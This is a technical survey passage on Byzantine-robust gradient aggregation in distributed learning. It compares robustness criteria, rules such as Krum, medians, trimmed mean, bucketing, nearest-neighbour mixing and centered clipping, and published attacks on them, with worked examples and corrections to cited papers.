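Karimireddy and colleagues treat the honest vectors as independent random vectors, with an expected squared distance of at most ρ² between any two. For i.i.d. gradients, ρ² is 2σ². Let ḡ be the average of the honest vectors. A rule F is a (δmax, c)-robust aggregator if, for every Byzantine fraction δ ≤ δmax,

E‖F − ḡ‖² ≤ c · δ · ρ².

In the definition of a (δmax, c)-robust aggregator, δmax is the breakdown point, and c measures the quality of the output when the Byzantine fraction δ is below δmax. (α, f)-Byzantine resilience requires only that the output point in roughly the correct direction and be limited in size. (δmax, c)-robustness also requires the error to shrink as δ decreases. When δ = 0, the rule must return the exact average, which Krum and the median do not.

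Karimireddy and colleagues prove that centered clipping, a rule covered in a later section, meets the definition with δmax = 0.1 and c = 4,000. With that value of c, the bound falls below ρ² only if fewer than one worker in 4,000 is Byzantine. They say they did not try to optimise the constants, so the result mainly shows how the error scales.

### Resilient averaging, without probability

The (f, λ)-resilient averaging of Farhadkhani and colleagues, introduced above for Multi-Krum, does not assume that the vectors are random, and it limits the error to λ times the diameter of the honest set. If all honest workers send the same vector, the diameter is zero and the rule must return that vector.

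No rule can have λ below f/(n − f), which is 0.25 for 25 workers and f = 5. Brute, which averages the tightest group of n − f vectors, comes within a factor of two of this limit. For the same n and f, the proven values of λ are 2.03 for the geometric median and 2.15 for the version of Krum with one more neighbour. For models with many parameters, the values are 2.24 for the trimmed mean and 5.59 for the coordinate-wise median.

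Farhadkhani and colleagues leave centered clipping out of the comparison. It requires the value of σ and a starting guess with a known error, and it may satisfy the definition only approximately.

This measure is weak because it depends on the diameter, which a single unusual honest worker can determine. Suppose 19 honest workers send 0 and another honest worker sends 1. The squared diameter is 1, but the variance is only 0.0475. A bound based on the diameter does not reflect how closely the other 19 agree.

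### (f, κ)-robustness

*Fixing by Mixing* replaces the diameter with the variance. A rule is (f, κ)-robust if, for any n vectors x₁, …, xₙ and any set S of n − f of them with average x̄,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² ≤ κ · (1/(n − f)) · Σ ‖xᵢ − x̄‖², summing over i in S.

This condition implies both of the earlier ones, because the variance of S equals half the average squared distance between two of its members, counting each member's zero distance to itself:

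- That average is at most the squared diameter, so the rule is (f, λ)-resilient with λ = √(κ/2).
- If the vectors are random, taking expectations gives a bound of κρ²/2, so c = κ/(2δ).

The reverse conversion, given above for Multi-Krum, loosens the bound by a factor that grows with the number of workers. When f ≥ 1, the same rules therefore have a bounded error under each criterion, but the size of that error can differ widely between criteria.

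A good κ falls in proportion to the Byzantine fraction f/n, because under the second implication c stays constant only if it does. No rule can have κ below f/(n − 2f), as proved in a later section.

A small κ still allows attackers to put the whole error into one coordinate, the weakness that Bulyan addresses. A stricter criterion, (f, ξ)-robust averaging, measures the honest vectors' variance only in their noisiest direction. If the noise is spread evenly over d coordinates, this variance is the total divided by d. Any rule that meets the stricter criterion is also (f, κ)-robust with κ = ξ. An (f, κ)-robust rule also meets the stricter criterion, but its ξ may be larger than κ by a factor of up to n − f or d, whichever is smaller.

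### From κ to convergence

Suppose that each honest worker sends the exact gradient of its own loss, and let Q be the average of these losses. Let G² bound the gradient dissimilarity: at every θ, the average squared distance between the honest gradients and ∇Q is at most G². The server uses a learning rate of 1/L, where L limits how fast each honest gradient changes. If R is the aggregated gradient, the argument runs as follows:

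1. By the definition of κ, ‖R − ∇Q‖² ≤ κG² in every round.
2. A step of −R/L lowers the loss by at least (‖∇Q‖² − ‖R − ∇Q‖²)/(2L), so the loss keeps falling while ‖∇Q‖² is above κG².
3. The total fall cannot exceed Q(θ₀) − Q*, where Q* is the lowest possible loss. Within T rounds, training therefore visits a point where ‖∇Q‖² ≤ κG² + 2L(Q(θ₀) − Q*)/T.

More rounds remove the second term but not κG². If the honest workers have identical losses, G is zero, and any rule with a finite κ is enough to bring the gradient to zero.

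The server cannot see ∇Q, so it does not know which of the visited points is best. *Fixing by Mixing* has it return the model at which the aggregated gradient was smallest, and states the bound

‖∇Q‖² ≤ 4κG² + 4L(Q(θ₀) − Q*)/T.

The 4 in front of κG² is too small for this choice of model. A counterexample has one parameter, two honest workers with losses Lθ²/2 + Gθ and Lθ²/2 − Gθ, one Byzantine worker, and the median as the aggregation rule, for which κ is 1. The model starts at θ = 2.9G/L, where the honest gradients are 3.9G and 1.9G. The attacker sends a very low number, so the median is 1.9G and the model moves to G/L. The attacker can then make the output alternate between 2G and −2G, so the model jumps between G/L and −G/L forever. The first output is the smallest in magnitude, so the server returns the starting point, where ‖∇Q‖² is 8.4G². For large T, the worst case is 9κG². The error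 is still proportional to κG², which is what matters when comparing rules.

*Fixing by Mixing* proves a similar bound in expectation for stochastic gradients when workers send momentum instead of their latest gradient. The term that remains is 36κG².

### The exact coefficient κ*

A rule that is (f, κ)-robust for one κ is also (f, κ)-robust for every larger κ. A large published κ may therefore reflect a loose proof rather than a weak rule, and a difference between two published values may reflect only how tight the proofs are. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles and colleagues define κ* as the smallest κ for which a rule is (f, κ)-robust. It is the largest ratio of squared error to honest variance over all sets of n vectors and all choices of which n − f are honest.

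Any proven κ is an upper bound on κ*, and any single data set gives a lower bound. For Krum with an odd number of workers, Bareilles and colleagues use a data set in which (n − 1)/2 vectors equal 1 and the rest equal 0. Krum returns 0, and if all the vectors equal to 1 come from honest workers, the ratio is (n − 1)/(n − 2f + 1). The coordinate-wise median and the geometric median also return 0, so the same lower bound applies to them.

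The table gives the upper bounds from *Fixing by Mixing* and Bareilles and colleagues, and the range they imply for κ*. Here, Krum and Multi-Krum count n − f − 1 neighbours, and the trimmed mean removes the f smallest and f largest values.

| Rule | Upper bound on κ* | Range for n = 7, f = 2 | Range for n = 25, f = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 6f(n − f)/(n − 2f)² | 0.67 to 6.7 | 0.33 to 2.7 |
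| Coordinate-wise median | 4(n − f)²/(n − 2f)² | 1.5 to 11.1 | 1.5 to 7.1 |
| Geometric median | 4(n − f)²/(n − 2f)² | 1.5 to 11.1 | 1.5 to 7.1 |
| Krum | (√2 + 1)²(n − f)/(n − 2f) | 1.5 to 9.7 | 1.5 to 7.8 |
| Multi-Krum, m = n − f | (√(n − 2f) + √(2f) + f/√(n − f))²/(n − 2f) | 2.7 to 7.1 | 1.3 to 4.4 |
| Floor for any rule | none | 0.67 | 0.33 |

The main theorem in *Byzantine Machine Learning* prints the Multi-Krum bound with the inequality reversed, as a lower bound on κ*. It is described in the surrounding text as an upper bound, which is also what the proof establishes. The lower bound fails when f = 0 and m = n, because Multi-Krum is then the plain average and its error is zero, while the formula gives 1.

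Multi-Krum's lower bound, 4f/(n − 2f), requires n > 3f. For seven workers, two of them Byzantine, the bound comes from an example where the honest values are −1, −1, 0, 0 and 0 and both Byzantine values are just below 1. The Byzantine values score slightly better than the two honest values of −1, so they replace them in the average. The output is about 0.4, while the honest mean is −0.4.

These ranges overlap too much to rank most of the rules. Bareilles and colleagues leave the exact coefficients of the trimmed mean and the two medians open, but the trimmed mean's follows from a short argument about a single coordinate:

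1. Raising an input never lowers the trimmed mean. For given honest values, the attackers therefore do the most damage by sending f values above all of them or f values below all of them.
2. If the Byzantine values are all above, the rule discards them along with the f lowest honest values. It returns the average of the n − 2f highest honest values.
3. Let D be the difference between that average and the average of the f discarded honest values. The error is fD/(n − f), and the honest variance is at least f(n − 2f)D²/(n − f)².
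4. Dividing the squared error by the variance gives at most f/(n − 2f), which is the floor.

*Fixing by Mixing* proves that if a bound on κ holds for every coordinate, it also holds for the whole vector. The trimmed mean therefore has κ* = f/(n − 2f), the best possible value. For seven workers and f = 2, the published upper bound is ten times this value. Under the first criterion, the trimmed mean has c = 1/(2(1 − 2δ)), which is 0.625 when 10% of the workers are Byzantine, compared with 4,000 for centered clipping.

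The same argument gives κ* for the median when n is odd. The median is at most the average of the (n − 2f + 1)/2 highest honest values, so κ* = (n − 1)/(n − 2f + 1), which is 1.5 in both columns of the table. With one Byzantine worker among 1,001, the median's coefficient is still 1, while the trimmed mean's is 0.001. Nearest-neighbour mixing, which a later section covers, can reduce the coefficients of the median and Krum to the order of f/n.

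### One data set is only a lower bound

In the seven-number example, the honest variance is 0.0904. The table shows the squared error divided by this variance for two attacks.

| Rule | Both send 10 | Both send 1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 71 | 0.28 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Median | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Krum, three neighbours | 0.22 | 2.34 |
| Krum, four neighbours | 0.02 | 2.34 |
| Multi-Krum, m = 5, four neighbours | 0 | 1.28 |

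Multi-Krum has a perfect score in the first column, and Krum beats the median. In the second column, however, Krum is the worst rule and the plain average ties with the median. Krum's 2.34 is also a higher lower bound than the published 1.5, so with seven workers and f = 2, Krum's worst case is definitely worse than the median's.

The definition of κ* also requires trying every possible honest set, because the server cannot know which workers are honest. When both attackers send 10, the honest workers might instead be those who sent 1.1, 1.3, 1.6, 10 and 10. For that set, the median's ratio rises from 0.28 to 0.68. An experiment can therefore show that a rule is bad, but κ* may still be larger than any ratio observed, however many attacks are tested.

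### Why the worst case can mislead

The data sets that determine κ* are unusual. For the median, almost half of all workers must have one value and the rest another. Real gradient noise is usually less extreme, so the rules can rank differently in practice than they do by κ*.

Suppose there are 25 workers with f = 5, and the honest noise is normally distributed and spread evenly over many coordinates. The attackers send enormous values, chosen to shift each rule's output as much as possible. The ratio is then about 0.17 for the trimmed mean, 0.13 for the coordinate-wise median and 0.07 for the geometric median. The trimmed mean does worst here, although it has the best κ*. It discards the five lowest honest values in every coordinate, which under normal noise shifts the average more than the attackers can shift the median.

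Experimental results in *Fixing by Mixing* also differ from the ranking by κ*. In one MNIST test, four of the 17 workers were Byzantine and the honest workers held very different data. The next table gives each rule's highest test accuracy during 800 rounds, averaged over five runs.

| Attack | Trimmed mean | Geometric median | Median | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Little Is Enough | 76.2% | 92.0% | 68.7% | 10.2% |
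| Fall of Empires | 70.0% | 65.6% | 19.5% | 10.3% |
| Label flipping | 36.9% | 93.9% | 33.3% | 12.8% |
| Sign flipping | 27.5% | 57.9% | 28.0% | 51.2% |
| Mimic | 89.8% | 96.9% | 64.0% | 86.8% |

The geometric median beat the trimmed mean under four of the five attacks, even though its κ* for 17 workers and f = 4 is at least 1.6, compared with 0.44 for the trimmed mean. *Fixing by Mixing* notes that mixing improved the trimmed mean's accuracy despite its κ already being of the best possible order, and suggests that an average-case analysis might explain this mismatch. κ* is useful for ruling out catastrophic failures, but it poorly predicts accuracy under a particular attack.

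### Rules built from clustering with outliers

Researchers designed most aggregation rules before working out their coefficients. In *Near-Optimal Resilient Aggregation Rules for Distributed Learning Using 1-Center and 1-Mean Clustering*, Yi, You and colleagues (2023) start from the criteria instead. The diameter in (f, λ)-resilience suggests finding the smallest ball that contains n − f vectors, which is 1-center clustering with outliers. The variance in (f, κ)-robustness suggests finding the point with the smallest total squared distance to its n − f nearest vectors, which is 1-mean clustering with outliers.

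Both problems are NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Yi and colleagues therefore consider only the received vectors as possible centres:

1. For each received vector, find the n − f vectors nearest to it, including itself.
2. Calculate its cost, which is the largest of these distances for the 1-center rule and the sum of their squares for the 1-mean rule.
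3. Take the vector with the lowest cost and return the average of its n − f nearest vectors.

The rule's 1-mean cost is at most twice the optimum, and the rule takes on the order of n²d operations, as Krum does. The 1-mean cost is the score used by the version of Krum with one more neighbour. The rule finds the vector that Krum selects and then averages that vector's neighbours, whereas Multi-Krum averages the vectors with the best scores.

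In the seven-number example, both rules return exactly 1.14 when the attackers send 10. When they send 1.7, the 1-center rule returns 1.34 (a ratio of 0.44) and the 1-mean rule returns 1.48 (a ratio of 1.28).

Each rule is near-optimal for the criterion it is based on. The 1-center rule has λ = (2√2 + 1)f/(n − f), which is within a factor of 3.83 of the lower bound. Brute is closer to the lower bound but far slower. The 1-mean rule has κ = 6f(n − f)/(n − 2f)², the same expression as the published bound for the trimmed mean.

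Two further claims about the 1-center rule do not hold. Yi and colleagues say that its κ also matches the floor up to a constant, but their formula contains 8f². With 20% Byzantine workers, the formula gives a κ of 19 for 25 workers and 179 for 250. They also claim that c is proportional to f/n, which would make the expected squared error of order δ²ρ². Karimireddy and colleagues state that no rule can achieve an error below the order of δρ². An error of order δ²ρ² is possible if honest vectors always stay within ρ of each other, but the definition limits only their expected squared distance.

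Yi and colleagues also argue that no rule can beat the average under every attack. In their example, seven honest and four Byzantine workers send two-dimensional vectors, and the server assumes f = 5. In a "sneak" attack, the Byzantine vectors lie among the honest ones, while in a "siege" attack, they surround the honest ones. The same 11 points can represent either attack, so the server cannot tell which one it faces, and a rule that beats the average under one attack does worse than the average under the other.

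One solution is to let the clients vote between two models that the server prepares by clustering. The first model comes from the vectors inside the tightest group of n − f, and the second from the vectors outside the tightest group of f. Each client tests both models on fresh data and votes for the one with the lower loss. The server offers only two models because, with more, honest votes could split and let a Byzantine minority win.

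Yi and colleagues compared aggregation rules on images of handwritten characters, with 35 clients, 14 of them Byzantine, and the same data distribution for every client. Across six attacks, the lowest accuracy was 62% with 1-center clustering, 61% with 1-mean clustering, and 20% with centered clipping, the best of the other rules. Under the Fall of Empires attack, accuracy was 79% with the plain average, 5% with the trimmed mean, and 1% with Krum, which fits the argument that no rule is always best.

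The comparison disadvantaged the geometric median by approximating it with a single Weiszfeld iteration, whose result distant vectors can easily distort. The main results also omit the clustering rules without the vote, so they do not show how much of the benefit comes from better aggregation and how much from letting clients test the model on their own data.

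## When gradient noise is skewed or clients hold different data

Robust rules discard values that lie far from the rest, which is safe only if honest workers send similar values. In a 2021 paper, Karimireddy and colleagues found that several popular rules can fail when honest values are spread out or skewed, even if no worker is Byzantine.

### Failures without an attacker

Suppose that each of 25 honest workers sends +1 or −1 with equal probability, so the true mean is 0. If 13 send +1 and 12 send −1, the average is 0.04, but Krum and both medians return 1, a full standard deviation from the truth. Adding workers doesn't reduce this error as long as the total is odd. Karimireddy and colleagues say that Bulyan also always returns +1 or −1, but its second phase averages several values, so with 25 workers Bulyan is certain to do so only if the server sets f to at least 4. The trimmed mean does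 much better, returning 0.07 when the server removes five values at each end.

In this example the errors are positive as often as negative, so they roughly cancel over many rounds. They no longer cancel if workers instead send +1 with probability 60% and −2 with probability 40%. The mean is then −0.2, but with many workers the median is almost always +1, so the server steps in the wrong direction in nearly every round.

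Both cases are consistent with the earlier theorems. Krum's theorem requires the noise to be much smaller than the gradient, but here the noise is larger than the gradient. Yin and colleagues' bound for the median includes an error of order 1/N, which doesn't shrink when each worker uses a single sample.

The second counterexample has a single peak and a long tail. Its probability density is 3/x⁴ for x ≥ 1, with a mean of 1.5, a variance of 0.75 and a median of about 1.26. Suppose the model has one parameter θ and training minimises its average squared distance to the data, so each worker sends θ − x. Averaging brings θ to 1.5 and the median brings it to 1.26, however many workers there are. If the server allows for 20% Byzantine workers, Krum settles near 1.23. The trimmed mean settles near 1.30, because removing equally many values from each end cuts off the long tail.

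This distribution has an infinite third moment, so it violates the skewness condition for the median. Its tail also falls too slowly to meet the sub-exponential condition in the theorems for the trimmed mean and the median of means. Krum's weaker guarantee still holds, but it is very loose. For 25 workers and f = 5, it allows a gradient of up to about 9.8, while the gradient where Krum stops is only 0.27.

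Karimireddy and colleagues formalize these examples. They prove that on some simple convex problems with bounded variance, SGD converges with averaging but almost surely misses the optimum with Krum, the coordinate-wise median or the geometric median. This holds for any number of workers, even if none is Byzantine.

The third counterexample uses MNIST images, with each class half as common as the one before it. The data are shuffled and divided among 16 workers, and each worker computes gradients from one image at a time. Gradients from the same class are similar, so the two most common classes, with 75% of the images, form the majority in most rounds. Models trained with Krum or either median stopped at about 75% accuracy because they learned only those two classes. The earlier theorem for the median assumes that each worker averages over all its samples, so it doesn't cover this test.

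Centered clipping and the trimmed mean did not have this limit. But the trimmed mean's result may be less impressive than it looks, because the paper defines the rule as removing a fraction δ of the values from each end. With no Byzantine workers, the rule removes nothing and is just the plain average.

Larger batches fix many of these failures. In the 60/40 example, if each of many workers averages five draws, the median of their averages is −0.2, equal to the mean. Karimireddy and colleagues accept that medians and Krum may be adequate for standard image recognition with large batches, where the noise is nearly normal. They advise caution with small batches, imbalanced datasets and language tasks.

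### Why larger batches don't help when clients differ

In federated learning, different clients' gradients can have different means. The gradient dissimilarity, bounded by G² as before, is the average squared distance between the honest clients' true gradients and their mean, ∇Q. If each honest client averages its gradient over b samples, the expected squared distance from ∇Q, averaged over these clients, is at most σ²/b + G², and larger batches reduce only the first term.

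Ten honest clients might each hold images of a different digit. They train a linear classifier with one weight for every combination of digit and pixel. The weights start at zero, so the classifier initially gives each digit a probability of 0.1. At a given pixel, each client's gradient for the "3" weight is the pixel's average brightness in that client's images, multiplied by −0.9 for the client with the 3s and by +0.1 for the others.

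Only the client with the 3s has a gradient that can raise this weight, and that gradient is the outlier. The median of the ten gradients is never negative, so the server never raises the weight. Averaging would raise it wherever 3s are brighter than the average digit. The same happens for all ten digits, so every client is an outlier on the one digit it holds. A trimmed mean that removes one value from each end discards the same information.

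The server cannot distinguish the honest outlier from an attack, because an attacker who wanted the classifier to predict "3" more often could send nearly the same vector.

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) presents an attack called mimic that exploits this problem. The Byzantine workers all copy one honest worker, so that worker's data count several times. During roughly the first pass through the data, they find the direction in which honest vectors differ most, then choose a worker whose vector lies far along it. No filter can remove the copies without also removing an honest vector. With five attackers among 25 workers, the plain average moves only a fifth of the way from the honest average towards the copied vector, but a majority-based rule can move much further.

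### Bucketing

The same paper proposes a simple repair, which the server applies in every round:

1. Put the n received vectors in random order.
2. Divide them into groups, or buckets, of s vectors.
3. Average the vectors in each bucket.
4. Apply an existing rule, such as Krum or a median, to the bucket averages.

Bucketing resembles the median of means, but the server draws new groups every round and usually keeps them small. Each honest bucket mixes several clients' data. With s clients per bucket, the expected squared distance between two honest buckets is 1/s of that between two honest clients. In the example with 13 votes of +1 and 12 of −1, pairing the workers makes the median 0 unless every pair agrees, which occurs in about one shuffle in 5,600.

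Bucketing, like the median of means, lowers the tolerance for Byzantine workers. With 25 workers, the median tolerates 12 bad workers without bucketing, six with buckets of two, and three with buckets of four. In the seven-number example, even buckets of two are too large, because six out of seven shuffles put the two 10s in different buckets and so corrupt two of the four. If the 10s share buckets with 0.7 and 1.0, and 1.1 shares one with 1.3, the median of the bucket averages is about 3.5.

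Karimireddy and colleagues prove that if the buckets are as large as the base rule can tolerate, the expected squared error is of order δρ², where ρ² bounds the expected squared distance between two honest vectors. The Byzantine fraction must be below ¼ for Krum and below ½ for the medians, and the bound for the coordinate-wise median also grows with the number of parameters. A rule with κ of order f/n would achieve the same order of error. But this result is an average over shuffles, whereas κ covers the worst case. *Fixing by Mixing* criticises bucketing because an unlucky shuffle can leave the honest vectors as far apart as before.

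The next table gives MNIST test accuracy with and without buckets of two. In both experiments, the researchers sorted the images by label before dividing them among the honest workers. The first experiment had no attackers, but the most common digit appeared about 500 times as often as the rarest. The second had balanced classes and five mimic attackers among 25 workers.

| Rule | No attack | No attack, bucketing | Mimic | Mimic, bucketing |
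|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centered clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

Bucketing helped Krum and both medians in each test, though Krum remained far behind under the mimic attack. None of the robust rules clearly beat the plain average, which the mimic attack hardly affects. The results therefore show how much harm these rules can do when clients hold different data, but they don't show that bucketing is enough against an attack that would defeat the average.

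Karimireddy and colleagues also tried four other attacks, again with five attackers among 25 workers, and bucketing improved almost every rule. In another test, where some workers had flipped their labels, Krum nearly always selected one of them when bucketing wasn't used. With buckets of two or three, it drew on the honest workers much more evenly.

### Nearest-neighbour mixing

*Fixing by Mixing* proposes a repair without random groups:

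1. For each received vector, find the n − f vectors nearest to it, including itself.
2. Replace the vector with the average of those n − f vectors.
3. Apply an existing rule to the n new vectors.

In the seven-number example, the five values nearest to each honest value are the honest ones, so mixing replaces every honest value with the honest mean, 1.14. It replaces each 10 with 4.8. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum then all return exactly 1.14. If both attackers send 1.7 instead, mixing reduces Krum's error from 0.46 to 0.34 but raises the median's from 0.16 to 0.20.

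Mixing does not reduce the number of vectors, so the server can still tolerate any Byzantine minority. Mixing requires on the order of n²d operations, as Krum does, whereas bucketing requires negligible computation.

If the original rule has robustness coefficient κ, the combination has a coefficient κ′ of at most

κ′ ≤ (8f/(n − f)) · (κ + 1).

The proof has four steps:

1. The n − f vectors nearest to an honest vector include all but at most f of the honest ones.
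2. The vectors that replace the missing ones must be close to that honest vector, or they would not be among its nearest neighbours. They can therefore move the average only a limited distance.
3. Averaged over the honest workers, the squared distance from a mixed vector to the original honest mean is at most 8f/(n − f) times the honest variance.
4. This squared distance is the sum of the mixed vectors' variance and the squared shift of their mean. The original rule multiplies the variance by at most κ, and combining its error with the shift gives the factor κ + 1.

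The improvement is large when few workers are Byzantine. With one Byzantine worker among 1,001, the median's coefficient falls from 1 to at most 0.016. But once at least a ninth of the workers are Byzantine, 8f/(n − f) is at least 1 and the bound exceeds the original κ. For 25 workers and f = 5, the median's exact coefficient is 1.5, while the bound with mixing is 5. The theorem therefore doesn't explain any benefit of mixing at the Byzantine fractions that most experiments use.

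Mixing also cannot protect every unusual client. Each average leaves out the f farthest vectors, so if one client's vector is the farthest from everyone else's, only that client's own average includes it. In the example with 25 votes, mixing with f = 5 gives a median of 0.3, which is much better than 1 but worse than the 0 that bucketing usually returns.

The experiments support mixing more strongly than the theory does. The table shows each method's lowest accuracy across the five attacks in the MNIST test described earlier. The average without an attack reached 98.0%.

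| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

Mixing gave every rule its best worst-case result, but it was not best in every test. For example, the geometric median did better with bucketing than with mixing under the label flipping, sign flipping and mimic attacks, and it did best with neither under the A Little Is Enough attack.

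On CIFAR-10, when clients' data differed moderately and two of the 17 workers were Byzantine and used the A Little Is Enough attack, bucketing with either median ended near 10% accuracy, no better than guessing. Mixing did much better, but the buckets may have been larger than necessary. *Fixing by Mixing* notes that the median and the trimmed mean were equivalent in this setting after bucketing, which would be true with buckets of three or four but not with the buckets of two that Karimireddy and colleagues found good enough. Buckets of three or four let two attackers spoil a third or more of the averages.

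### Approaches that reduce the differences themselves

Both repairs help the server estimate the honest clients' average, but they do not make the clients' data more alike. Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning*, cite mixing as the way to bring standard rules to a κ of order f/n. They point out that when all clients must share one model, some error remains even if each client has unlimited data. A later section covers this limit.

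They solve this by sharing only part of the model. All clients use the same representation, which turns an input into a list of features, but each client fits its own final layer, called a head. In each round, a client fits its head to one batch of data, computes the representation's gradient on another batch, and sends only that gradient to the server, smoothed by momentum. If the shared representation can fit every client's data with a suitable head for each client, the honest gradients become more alike as training improves the representation. The error bound then has no permanent term for differences between clients, and it shrinks with more rounds and more samples per client.

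The guarantee depends on that condition, and its proof also assumes that clients fit their heads exactly. If clients' inputs need different features, sharing a representation would not remove the disagreement.

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Data via Gradient Splitting* attributes the failures of robust aggregation rules to high dimension as well as to differences between clients, and splits each gradient into low-dimensional pieces.

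Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, instead give the server a small, vetted dataset. The server uses it to compute a trusted direction, then turns each client's update towards that direction and rescales it. Because the server no longer relies only on agreement between clients, the method can relax the usual limit on the Byzantine fraction. But someone must collect and check the dataset, and if it represents only some of the clients, the trusted direction will favour them.

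## Centered clipping and worker momentum against attacks spread over many rounds

The rules described so far treat each round separately. They limit how far attackers can move one update, but attackers can push in the same direction every round. Suppose that in one coordinate, the server's output each round has random noise with standard deviation σ and a bias of 0.1σ. In a single round, the noise hides the bias. Over 100 rounds, the bias adds up to 10σ. The noise also adds up to only about 10σ, because errors of opposite sign partly cancel. After 10,000 rounds, the bias is 1,000σ and the noise is about 100σ.

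To counter such attacks, the server needs information about what each worker sent in the past. Worker momentum provides this with little overhead, because each honest worker sends a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one. Karimireddy and colleagues combine worker momentum with centered clipping, a rule that limits how far each worker's vector can lie from a guess of the average.

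### Biases that pass for noise

The attackers in *A Little Is Enough* don't need to see what the honest workers send. With i.i.d. data, they can estimate the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate from their own gradients. They then take three steps:

1. Calculate how many honest workers they would need for a majority, which is ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − f.
2. Find a number z such that about this many honest values lie more than z standard deviations above the mean.
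3. Send the mean plus z standard deviations in every coordinate, from every Byzantine worker.

When 24 of 50 workers are attackers, they need two honest workers to lie beyond z, and the paper sets z to 1.75. Its calculation divides two by the total of 50 workers, although only the 26 honest ones can lie beyond z. Karimireddy and colleagues divide by the number of honest workers, which would give a z of about 1.43.

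The same vector works against Krum. If each of d coordinates has standard deviation s, the squared distance from the attack vector to an honest one is about ds²(1 + z²), while two honest vectors are about 2ds² apart. When z is below 1, the attack vector is closer to the honest vectors than they are to each other. Because Krum returns a single vector, one attacker may be enough for the attack to succeed.

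According to *A Little Is Enough*, corrupting 20% of the workers reduced a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by 50%. Attackers could also choose a vector within the same range that planted a backdoor without hurting accuracy.

### Reversing small gradients

Gradients shrink as training approaches a minimum. A robust rule may keep its output within a fixed distance of the true gradient, but once the gradient is shorter than that distance, the output can point the opposite way. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) exploit this in *Fall of Empires*, where the Byzantine workers send −ε times the average honest gradient.

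The best ε for an attacker depends on the aggregation rule. Attackers want a large ε against the median. For example, if three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 and two Byzantine workers send −4 and −2, the median is −0.1, while the honest mean is 0.1. Krum calls for a small ε, so that the attackers' identical vectors stay near the honest ones.

Xie and colleagues prove that the attack reverses the median's expected output when n = 2f + 1 and every coordinate of the true gradient is smaller than s/√(n − f − 1), where s is the honest standard deviation. The result fails for some noise. If honest values are usually slightly positive and very rarely huge, they can all be positive, which makes the median positive too. For normally distributed noise, the condition is stricter than necessary. With 13 honest workers and 12 attackers, it requires a gradient below 0.29s, but the lowest honest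 value averages 1.67s below the mean.

The attack does not contradict Krum's theorem. With ε = 1, the proof that the attack works requires at least 39 workers, 18 of them Byzantine, and distances between honest vectors that are at least as large as the norm of the average honest vector. With these numbers of workers, Krum's theorem applies only if the noise is below 0.9% of the gradient's norm. Xie and colleagues propose that a rule's expected output should never have a negative inner product with the true gradient, which is a weaker version of condition (i) in (α, f)-Byzantine resilience.

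### Why the server must track who sent what

Karimireddy and colleagues prove that any method that ignores which worker sent which vector has some unavoidable error. They call such a method permutation-invariant because reshuffling the vectors among the workers in every round never changes its result.

The theorem assumes that the loss Q is strongly convex with constant μ (written λ in earlier sections) and that honest gradients are unbiased with variance at most σ². If δn ≥ 4(1 + log t), for every permutation-invariant method there is a problem on which the expected loss after t rounds exceeds its minimum by at least the order of δσ²/μ.

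The proof compares two cases with one parameter θ:

1. In the first case, every worker is honest and the loss is μθ²/2 − Gθ, with G = σ√(δ/6). Each worker sends the low value μθ − σ√(6/δ) with probability δ/6, and μθ otherwise. These values average to the true gradient, μθ − G.
2. In the second case, the loss is μθ²/2 and honest workers always send μθ. In each round, the attackers draw a random number with the same distribution as the number of low values in the first case, and that many of them send the low value.
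3. With probability at least one half, this number never exceeds f during the t rounds. The server then receives the same collection of vectors in both cases.
4. The best models are G/μ and 0. A method that returns the same model in both cases must exceed the minimum loss by at least G²/(8μ), or δσ²/(48μ), in one of them.

This covers Krum, both medians, the trimmed mean and Bulyan, because each uses only the current vectors and treats all workers alike. It also covers rules in which the server stores its own past outputs but not who contributed to them, such as centered clipping without worker momentum.

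The theorem assumes that the same workers are Byzantine throughout. The low values come from all workers in the first case but always from the same f workers in the second, so a server that keeps records can eventually tell the cases apart. If the attackers could corrupt different workers in every round, records would not help, and the lower bound would apply to every method. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance to stop attackers from changing identities. Dorfman and colleagues' result, mentioned in the first section, allows a limited number of changes in which workers are Byzantine.

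The condition on δn is stricter than necessary because it comes from a loose estimate of the probability in step 3. With 25 workers and f = 5, the condition fails after the first round, but calculating the probability directly shows that the construction works for about 4,900 rounds.

The theorem proves only that an error remains, not the "divergence" mentioned in the paper's abstract. That error is proportional to σ², so larger batches reduce it. The construction also uses rare, very large gradients, and with lighter-tailed noise it is harder for attackers to pass off harmful gradients as honest ones.

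### Centered clipping

Centered clipping starts from a guess v of the honest average and a radius τ. It has three steps:

1. For each vector gᵢ, compute the difference gᵢ − v.
2. If the difference is longer than τ, shorten it to length τ without changing its direction.
3. Add the average of the n differences to v.

In symbols, the new v is v + (1/n) Σ (gᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖gᵢ − v‖). The server can repeat this update from the new v, but Karimireddy and colleagues run it once per round by default, starting from the previous round's output.

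With a guess of 1.0 and τ = 0.5, the differences in the seven-number example are −0.3, 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 9 and 9. Clipping reduces the last three to 0.5. The seven differences then average 0.23, so the output is 1.23. Its error is 0.09, less than the median's 0.16. The attackers would do better by sending very low values, which would make the output 0.94 and the error 0.20.

Each pass takes on the order of nd operations, as averaging does. Karimireddy and colleagues add that the rule is compatible with secure aggregation. But if clients have to shorten their own vectors, a Byzantine client can skip that step, much as it can lie about its weight in RFA.

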